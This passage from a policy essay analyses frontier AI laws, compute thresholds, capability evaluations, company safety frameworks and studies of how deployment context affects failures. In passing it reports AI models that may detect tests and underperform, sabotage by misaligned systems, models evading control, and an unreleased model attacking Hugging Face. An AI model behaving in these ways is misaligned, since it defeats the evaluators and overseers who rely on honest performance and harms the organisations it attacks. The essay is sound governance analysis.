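where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (not the number of uses, as in the earlier formula) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The 6 comes from how training works. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, or 4N.

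Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is above the EU's threshold and below California's. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both.

Selling the smaller model to every hospital in Europe would not change its training compute, nor would restricting the larger one to a handful of chemists. More training would increase it. The smaller model would cross the EU's threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens. If the larger model's developer used another 7 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26 and California's law would apply.

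Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which rewrote the Illinois bill in May, does not hold the original developer responsible for the new version if an unrelated person modifies its model, for example a customer who fine-tunes it. That person becomes a frontier developer only if they meet the definition with respect to the new version.

### What compute thresholds miss

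Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because small models keep outperforming much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She expected the kinds of thresholds available at the time to fail to reduce risk.

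For example, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. V3 was nevertheless one of the strongest models available, and a month later DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and coding. Neither would count as a frontier model in California. The EU's presumption would not have covered them either, but the Commission could still have designated them on the basis of their capabilities.

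R1 did so well partly because it works through a problem at length before answering. Answering takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 7 × 10^13 operations on a 500-token reply and twenty times as many on a 10,000-token one. The longer reply is often much better, but training compute includes none of these operations. Brundage and colleagues cite this "test-time compute", along with reinforcement learning, as a reason not to base a law on one particular way of using computers. The state laws do at least include reinforcement learning.

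Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. An amendment to New York's law removed its coverage of distilled models.

Biden's order had a second threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, set at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. The state laws have no equivalent and apply only to foundation models, so they don't cover a model built solely to design proteins, however much compute its training takes. The definition proposed by Brundage and colleagues has the same gap, which they suggest filling with separate thresholds for particular dangers.

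Compute thresholds also become outdated as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute halved every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2029, well below California's threshold, and half that in 2030, below the EU's too. At the same time, cheaper chips bring a growing number of ordinary models above the thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, had counted 33 models over 10^25 by June 2025, the earliest being GPT-4 from 2023. It projects about 30 notable models over 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

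Only a handful of models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The threshold in the state laws therefore still covers few models, although developers rarely publish how much compute they use and outside counts are mostly estimates.

The complaint is more pressing in Europe. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio has also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by spring 2026 it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in October 2026.

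*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls it "governance misspecification" when a technical term in a law drifts away from the law's purpose. One of its examples is the American export limit on fast computers, which became less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries even as officials revised it.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though the legislature need not act on its advice. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, and whether the test is simple and open to outside verification. Compute does well on the first two, but a capability test fails the first outright, so the criteria favour keeping some version of the compute threshold that Hooker objected to.

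### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. They recommend using it as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then assessing those models by other methods.

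The laws do mostly use compute in this way. Crossing a compute threshold triggers duties for the developer but is not a legal finding that the model is dangerous. In California, a large developer that crosses the threshold must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and what it does if a model has them. It must also summarise the results of these assessments when it releases a model. In the EU, the duties include evaluating the model, testing it against attack, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

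The harm done by wrongly counting a model as frontier depends on the jurisdiction. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax", but California's law requires little of a small company that crosses the threshold. When the company releases a model, it must publish its website address, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents and not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later regulation, and including a few harmless models doesn't matter much for that purpose.

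The complaint is fairer in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower, the heavier duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. In the EU, however, a developer can argue for an exemption from the heavier duties.

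The bigger weakness of the reply is that the threshold can miss models that should be examined. Doctors accept a crude screening test if it rarely misses a case, because they will examine everyone it flags and nobody else. Under the three state laws, nobody has to examine a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, and no official can order an examination. California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed. The EU's design handles this better, provided that the Commission uses its power to designate models.

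The closer look is also narrower than "further scrutiny" suggests. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If an AI office assistant broke into 2,000 companies in a year and did $1 million of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but a court that treated each break-in as a separate incident would find that none met the $1 billion threshold.

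A few of the duties do take the setting of use into account. Developers must describe a model's intended uses, and large developers must also assess the risks of using it inside the company. The second duty covers risks like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the EU's rules may apply to unreleased models too.

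Defenders of frontier laws can add that other laws deal with use. The EU's Act, for instance, has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which depend on what a system is for rather than how much compute went into it. But these rules were postponed in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives December 2027 as the start date for the first of them and August 2028 for the rest. The Commission could fine the maker of a general-purpose model sixteen months before any of them takes effect. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, so it does not prove that officials care more about frontier models. Still, because the rules do not yet apply, defenders cannot cite them as evidence that the law already covers context.

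### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead that a law should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as high spending on AI research and development, and cover their conduct as a whole. They argue that much of the risk lies in how a company behaves, including how it guards its models and research secrets, what it lets models do internally, and whether anyone there can stop a release. A rule about companies would also still work if training methods changed, which a rule about training compute might not, and it would not apply to start-ups and university labs.

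Both men also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes a similar argument about inspections. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from tests of a single component, since risk also depends on the company's hardware, software and decision-making. This is close to the STS critics' point about context, but it covers only the context within the company.

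The state laws already go some way in this direction, because their revenue test applies to the developer. New York will also require large developers to file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Developers there can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for breaking their own safety frameworks, according to New York State Senate records. But all three states apply the revenue test only after the compute test, so a company with $50 billion in revenue has no obligations under these laws if all its models stay under 10^26 operations.

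Revenue is also an odd measure of a young company. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model using ten times the states' compute threshold without having sold anything. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework. A threshold based on research spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would cover this company. But it might miss a company that had learned to build strong models cheaply, the same problem DeepSeek posed for compute thresholds.

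A developer-based law would do less for critics whose main concern is how organisations use AI. A hospital that buys a model and uses it to sort patients, or a benefits office that uses one to flag claims for fraud, is not a developer. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are designed for such uses, and place duties on the organisations that use the systems as well as the companies that supply them.

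## Assessing risk by testing what a model can do

Frontier AI laws require developers to assess severe risks but mostly let them choose the method. The usual method is to test whether a model has abilities that could cause severe harm, and to add safeguards if it does. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics and researchers at non-profits.

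The 2023 paper "Model evaluation for extreme risks" deals with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It calls on developers to find out whether a model could cause such harm and whether it would tend to. It lists nine dangerous capabilities: hacking, deception, manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation (such as whether it is in a test), and spreading copies of itself.

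Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it uses them harmfully of its own accord. Because of this assumption, the initial judgement depends little on the setting in which the model is used. For example, testers don't need to know how many people want to build a biological weapon, because they assume that somebody does.

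### From a feared harm to a release decision

In outline, a developer that follows this approach does seven things:

1. Choose a severe harm, such as a terrorist releasing a pathogen.
2. Work out which abilities a model would need to cause the harm or help someone else cause it.
3. Build tests of those abilities.
4. Draw out the best performance that a determined user could get from the model.
5. Compare the results with a threshold.
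6. Apply safeguards if the model is over the threshold, or too close to it for comfort.
7. Decide whether to release the model, and to whom.

One harm that Anthropic considered in its February 2026 risk report, for example, was that AI might speed up research in fields such as cyberwarfare or AI itself so much that it upset the balance of power within or between countries. The relevant ability was doing nearly all the work of top research teams. Anthropic used AI research as a proxy for the other fields because it understands AI research best.

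Nobody has a test of whether a model can replace a whole research team, so Anthropic tested for an easier task, matching an entry-level researcher, because a model that can't do that can't replace a team either. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable Anthropic model the report covers, solved about 21 of 45 hard software problems on average. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research exercises. On another set, Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher only if the model scored below 0.6, and it scored 0.613.

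Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on its tools. None thought so. They said, for example, that it could not manage a vague, week-long task. Anthropic concluded that the model was far from automating all of the company's research, rated the risk of catastrophe "very low", and decided that the safeguards it recommends above the threshold were not yet necessary.

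METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One possible objection is that the test meant to rule out the ability no longer did so, so the conclusion relied heavily on the opinions of 16 employees.

Getting the best performance out of a model is also harder than it sounds. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could greatly improve its answers. Repetition helps as well. If a model completes a task on one try in five, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

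1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

An attacker who can make several attempts and tell which one worked would succeed 89% of the time, while a tester who ran the task once would report a 20% success rate. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests used neither step-by-step reasoning nor the best of several attempts, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. A model might also detect a test and perform below its ability, which Shevlane and colleagues gave as a reason not to rely on behaviour alone.

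Anthropic used to have a simple rule for the last two steps. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model that was far enough below the thresholds, or one above a threshold if the required safeguards were in place. Neither condition depended directly on how many people would use the model or what for, although the safeguards could.

### What frontier safety frameworks contain

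Companies set out their thresholds and safeguards in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, compared 12 of the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most companies track two to four kinds of risk, chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

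The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds. It calls them "capability or usage" thresholds.

| Concern | What puts an AI system over the threshold | Does actual use count? |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy one with catastrophic potential | No |
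| New chemical and biological weapons | It could stand in for the few experts able to design one | No |
| Sabotage by a misaligned system | People rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough that sabotage leading towards a global catastrophe is plausible | Yes |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Indirectly, through the pace of progress |

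Doubling the speed of progress is precisely defined as making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Most thresholds in the 12 frameworks are much vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found companies promising to act on "meaningful uplift" to someone making a weapon without explaining how much help is meaningful. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which users may get around them. Anthropic still writes that it can't give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a system has crossed a threshold. In practice, people at the company often have to judge whether a result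 crosses one.

Crossing a capability threshold also determines less about what a developer will do than it used to. In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it couldn't commit to the latter unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a sufficiently capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors.

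### What the model and its testers cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how it is used. Their main example is phishing, where an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. The attacker needs the model only to write this text, which contains nothing malicious. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives.

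A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Testing the model runs into the same problem. If testers ask for a persuasive message about a deadline and get one, they learn only that the model can write persuasively, which it was built to do. Whether the message would cause harm depends on facts outside the model, such as what is on the attacker's server and whether the recipient's email filter blocks the message.

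Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media did 50 times as much damage as false content in the case of vaccine hesitancy. A propagandist could ask a scrupulously honest model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

They extend the argument to biological weapons, where it is weaker. Information about making pathogens is already online, they say, and the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are ordinary biology questions. They accept that AI could also help with the hard parts, but criticise an OpenAI study for testing only whether a model helped people find information. They thought the study improved on earlier work by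 comparing the model with the internet, but it did not test whether AI helps someone get access to a laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute part of this in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the think tank RAND. They argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on the assumption that attackers will be held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can complete difficult laboratory work, but making an explosive differs from growing a virus, and an attacker would still need materials and equipment.

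Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to keep testing for dangerous abilities but to use the results differently. They think testers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare. They see no point in asking whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. If a model can carry out a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the evidence, the operators of email systems and corporate networks need to know. Under a frontier safety framework, the same result would go mainly to the people deciding on the model's release.

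The essay is mostly about misuse, and it allows for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. The argument has also become less persuasive for cyberattacks since 2024, because models increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks themselves. An agent that writes the email, takes over the account and copies the files has much more context than a model that only writes the email, though it may still be unable to check whether the network's owner hired the user to test its security. The phishing email example doesn't apply when an agent attacks a system that nobody asked it to attack, because there is no user with a hidden purpose.

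Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that some measures belong in the model, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. They still disagree about how often changing the model is worth the trouble, and the answer will vary from one harm to the next.

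### A risk chain

Some frontier-risk researchers have since reached a similar conclusion about capability tests. Jackson, Raman and colleagues work on the frontier agenda's central concerns, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, they write that tests centred on capability "do not constitute direct measures of risk". They describe a capability as a source of risk. The tests help to show whether a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it for harm or how bad the result would be.

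A simple calculation shows the difference. For deliberate attacks, it is easier to count attempts by attackers than all uses of a model, so the earlier formula becomes

expected incidents per year = attempts × chance of success × share that a new defence lets through

In a hypothetical example, attackers attempt a type of crime 1,000 times a year, and a new model raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

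| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Share let through | Expected incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 1,000 | 0.1% | All | 1 |
| With the model | 1,000 | 0.3% | All | 3 |
| With the model and a new defence | 1,000 | 0.3% | One third | 1 |
| With the model and fewer attackers | 100 | 0.3% | All | 0.3 |

The model has the same abilities in the last three rows, so it would get the same score on any test, but the expected number of incidents varies tenfold. The new defence exactly cancels the effect of the model. With only 100 attempts a year, there are fewer incidents with the model than there were with 1,000 attempts and no model.

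Capability can affect context, so different people cannot measure the two separately and then multiply the results. A tool that triples the chance of success will probably also attract more criminals. If it doubles the number of attempts to 2,000, the expected incidents rise to 6 a year, and a defence that stops two thirds of them only reduces the figure to 2. In that case, capability has changed both the number of attempts and the chance of success. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI-assisted hacking in which AI can change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step and the size of the damage.

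The calculation also leaves out severity. An expected 0.3 incidents a year is about one every three years, which would be a minor nuisance for gift card theft but intolerable for deliberately started pandemics. Anthropic gives severity as a reason for concentrating on biological weapons, arguing in its February report that the consequences are bad enough to make the expected harm substantial even if few people try.

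Filling in such a table for a real threat is difficult. Jackson and colleagues discuss three sources of numbers, and all of them have serious problems:

- Tests become too easy for the best models, and a model may recognise that it is in one.
- Incident records seldom show what AI contributed. As more attackers use AI, there will also be fewer attacks without it to compare against.
- Experts are slow and expensive to consult, and they struggle to give informed estimates without data from the other two sources.

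The numbers also depend on one another. A risk model with five numbers has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten numbers has 45. Most current risk models assume no correlations, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Most of what matters is missing from a capability score and may enter a risk model only as a guess. Jackson and colleagues still see value in building a risk model, partly because people have to write down their guesses, which others can then challenge.

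### Capability as a precondition

The chain also gives frontier-risk researchers their best reason for starting with capability. As in the office-assistant example, a model that lacks a necessary ability adds no incidents, however poor the defences are. A developer that can show its model lacks such an ability can rule out added harm without estimating how many terrorists there are. No other number in the chain is as useful for this, since nobody can show that there will be no attempts.

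Anthropic argued this way about automated research in February 2026. It considered the model's limited abilities enough to keep the risk low, so it did not discuss usage separately in that part of the report.

The argument only works for scarce abilities. AI phishing requires a model that can write fluent emails, but so many models can do this that withholding one more would achieve little. The argument works much better for designing a new pathogen, if only a few hundred people in the world could otherwise do it.

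A low score on a capability test can rule out a harm, if the testers tried hard enough, but a high score can't show that the harm is likely. The tests are therefore most informative about weak models, and developers' new models are increasingly strong. By February 2026, according to Anthropic's log, it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached the company's threshold for AI research, and doing so took more subjective judgement than the company would like. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said at the time that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities.

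Outsiders are having the same difficulty. In November, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next risk report, which covered its models as of mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If both judgements are right, low capability can't fully explain the low risk. Assessors would have to rely more on how people use the models, how the models behave and what safeguards surround them, which critics wanted them to examine from the start.

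Another reason to test capability first is that developers can do it before release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test even earlier, using smaller models to decide whether to train a large one at all. But capability tests are only the starting point. They also wanted developers to release models gradually and keep assessing them, because nobody can fully anticipate how a model will behave among real users.

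Timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because nobody can recall them afterwards. A company that hosts its own model can ban a user, remove a tool or shut the service down, but it has none of these controls over a copy on somebody else's computer. Others can also retrain the copy to undo its safety training. The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last chance to control what the model will do, and the model's abilities are among the few things the developer can know at that point.

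That is a strong argument for testing capability before publishing weights, but the results don't settle whether to publish. Defenders can keep improving email filters and patching software afterwards, and those defences work against every model. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If attackers already have an equally good model, another one adds little. They reported that the marginal risk of open models was low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. Those judgements were about the models of early 2024, and anyone using them today would have to repeat the comparison.

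The case for relying on capability tests is weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that identifying a malicious customer afterwards is much easier than judging a single request. A developer that investigates can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the attack itself, which gives it some of the context the model lacked.

### Whether frameworks act on the setting of use

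The researchers who proposed these tests did consider the setting in which a model is used. Shevlane and colleagues listed "factors beyond the AI system" first among the limitations, and warned against trusting test results too much. They left out harms from models that do important tasks badly. They also left out "structural" risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, and said that testing a model reveals less about these risks.

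An appendix to their paper lists nine things that a developer could change about a deployment after a worrying result:

- how many people and applications use the model;
- which uses are prohibited;
- whether it serves many purposes or a few;
- how long it can act without a person;
- which tools it has;
- how much of the model users can reach or retrain;
- how closely the provider monitors what it produces;
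- whether it can plan across many users' conversations;
- whether to release a smaller or altered version.

All but the last of these factors can change the risk without changing the underlying model, but the developer can adjust all of them. The list leaves out how many people want to cause the harm and how well their targets can defend themselves. In the risk chain, the first corresponds to the number of attempts, and the second does much to determine whether an attempt succeeds.

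Company frameworks have a similar gap. Stelling and colleagues gave 10 of the 12 companies a score of 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside the company, such as attackers becoming more skilled or finding cheaper ways to improve a model's performance. No company stated the maximum risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. NVIDIA's framework multiplies likelihood by severity and by how observable a problem is, but this calculation didn't seem to be connected to any scenario of how harm would happen.

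Meta went further than most by including the target's defences in a threshold. One of its scenarios is a model that can, without human help, break into a large company's network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. This description is more informative than "advanced hacking ability", but it assumes stronger defences than many organisations have. The hypothetical office assistant described earlier, which broke into computers running out-of-date software, could cause serious damage without coming near Meta's threshold.

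Stelling and colleagues graded only published documents, so a company may do more or less than it promises. They checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. SaferAI had helped write the framework that came third, and four SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper on risk modelling, so the two studies are not fully independent. Anthropic's framework came first with only 34%, and the company has since rewritten it.

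The rewritten policy takes more account of context. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers the threats it considered, its models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. In the February report, Anthropic judged that some of its models had met the usage threshold for sabotage, because they wrote large amounts of critical code and had extensive access to sensitive assets. It then had to argue on other grounds that sabotage was unlikely. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has separate sections on harm from internal and external use, and a long appendix on how the company monitors its staff's use of the models.

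Anthropic also makes some judgements about the world outside the company. It left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its February analysis because difficulty getting materials holds attackers back more than lack of knowledge does. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument about biology, but Anthropic finds it less reassuring there. Anthropic called the likelihood of a chemical or biological attack very uncertain, and its two thresholds for those weapons still depend only on what a model could help someone do.

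A company may also fail to apply a safeguard everywhere, even when its framework requires the right one. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers were off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months. No test of the model's knowledge of biology could have revealed this, because finding it required checking which conversations went through the filter.

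There is better evidence that safeguards can affect a release decision. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that it had also limited its own employees' use of a model while it strengthened monitoring. The company delayed models that were ready because their safeguards were not, so at least one developer does more than mention deployment factors. Capability still set the standard, since Amodei said the classifiers fell short of what more capable models require. He did not give a figure for how good they would have to be by January, when the company will decide whether to wait longer.

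## Evidence on how capability and context produce harm

The numbers in the risk chain were invented to show how capability and context could combine. To measure how they do combine, researchers have to run weaker and stronger models in both worse and better settings and count the failures in each combination. Two studies from 2026 came close to this, one with AI agents and one with radiology questions. Both counted mistakes rather than attacks, so the evidence on deliberate harm comes from individual cases.

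### Weak and strong agents in two contexts

In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) built agents for healthcare and finance on three of Meta's Llama models: a weak one with 8 billion parameters, a mid-level one with 70 billion, and the newer, stronger Llama 4 Maverick. Bousetouane tested each agent in two contexts. The poor context had weak instructions, little reference material, loosely specified tools and few guardrails. The engineered context improved all of these and added records of how the organisation governed the agent.

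The agents went through 10,000 turns of conversation containing traps meant to provoke unsafe actions, misuse of tools or invented facts. Other language models judged whether each turn was defective.

| Agent | Defective turns, poor context | Defective turns, engineered context | Rate divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.44% | 52.13% | 1.9 |
| Mid-level | 49.79% | 0.54% | 92 |
| Strong | 48.98% | 0.84% | 58 |

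In the poor context, replacing the weak agent with the strong one multiplied the defect rate by 0.498. For the weak agent, improving the context multiplied it by 0.530. If the two effects simply multiplied, the strong agent in the engineered context would have had a defect rate of

98.44% × 0.498 × 0.530 = 26%

The real figure was 0.84%, about thirty times lower. Much of that gap comes from using percentages, though. A defect rate can't go above 100%, so the rate for an agent that already fails 98% of the time can barely rise. Odds, the number of defective turns for each clean one, have no upper limit.

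The weak agent's odds of a defect fell from 63 in the poor context to 1.09 in the engineered one, a 58-fold drop. The strong agent's fell from 0.96 to 0.0085, a 113-fold drop. Measured in odds, the effects of capability and context roughly multiply. If they multiplied exactly, the strong agent would have had about 27 defects in its 1,666 turns in the engineered context, but it had 14. Some of that difference could be chance because the counts are so small.

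Knowing only which model an agent uses is therefore little help in predicting how it will perform. The weak agent in the engineered context failed about as often as the strong agent in the poor one (52% and 49%). Bousetouane also gave each of the twelve combinations of model, context and industry a separate ten-turn exam. All six in the poor context failed, and so did both weak agents in the engineered context. The other four passed, so an agent needed both a good enough model and a good enough context to pass.

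Extra capability made almost no difference beyond the mid-level model. That may not hold for the best models of 2026, which are far stronger than Maverick and might infer what a vague instruction means.

Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes the testing tool, and his conclusion is an argument for using it. He warns that the traps were adversarial and that these rates don't predict failures in ordinary use. The engineered context also changed several things at once, so the results don't show whether the instructions, the tools or the guardrails had the most effect.

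### Radiology questions with and without help

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 written multiple-choice questions about radiology to 34 openly available models with 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Every model answered every question under six conditions, which differed in what the model received besides the question. A radiologist had marked in advance which answers could lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. A wrong answer marked this way counted as a high-risk error. Wind and colleagues called a model dangerously overconfident when it also kept to such an answer after being asked repeatedly.

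| What the model received besides the question | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A radiologist's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| That explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Text retrieved from Radiopaedia, a reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report that an AI system compiled from Radiopaedia | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
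| As much retrieved text as the model could take in | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors between models and conditions, while model family explained 8%. The figures were 43% and 9% for accuracy, and 38% and 17% for dangerous overconfidence. Wind and colleagues conclude that safety in this test was a property of the deployment.

Those percentages are weaker evidence against capability testing than they appear. A model family, such as Qwen or Llama, can include both very small and very large models. These size differences are a large part of what people mean by capability, but the analysis leaves them in the 43% of variation in high-risk errors that neither family nor condition explains. If differences between individual models accounted for all of that 43%, family and individual model together would explain 51% of the variation, slightly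 more than the condition does.

The radiologist who wrote the helpful explanations also knew the right answers, and Wind and colleagues treat that condition as an upper limit that no hospital could reproduce. Without the two conditions based on these explanations, average accuracy varies by less than five points, from 73.5% to 78.1%. Model families differed by about 18 points when they had no help. Realistic choices of context therefore mattered much less than one would infer from the headline figures.

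A more useful finding for the critics is that higher accuracy sometimes came with greater danger. The AI-compiled report was more accurate than simple retrieval but produced more high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence, so a hospital choosing between the two on accuracy alone would have picked the more dangerous system.

When models had no help, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors, and every model got the worst question wrong. The danger would therefore depend heavily on which patients a clinic sees, and a model's average score does not reflect this.

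A second radiologist agreed with the first on only about 60% of the high-risk labels, so the absolute rates are uncertain. Comparisons between the six conditions are more reliable because the same labels applied to all of them. None of the questions included an image, so they left out much of radiology.

### Why these results do not extend to catastrophe

Both studies are about everyday reliability. They support the method claim for harms caused by a model's mistakes, such as misreading a drug chart, but there are several reasons not to apply their results to the catastrophes that frontier-risk researchers worry about.

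More capable models usually make fewer mistakes, but they are also more useful to attackers. Better context, such as clear instructions, good reference material and well-specified tools, would likewise help a criminal's agent as much as a hospital's. Neither study varied who was using the model, what they wanted or how well their targets could defend themselves, which are the parts of the deployment context that matter most for an attack.

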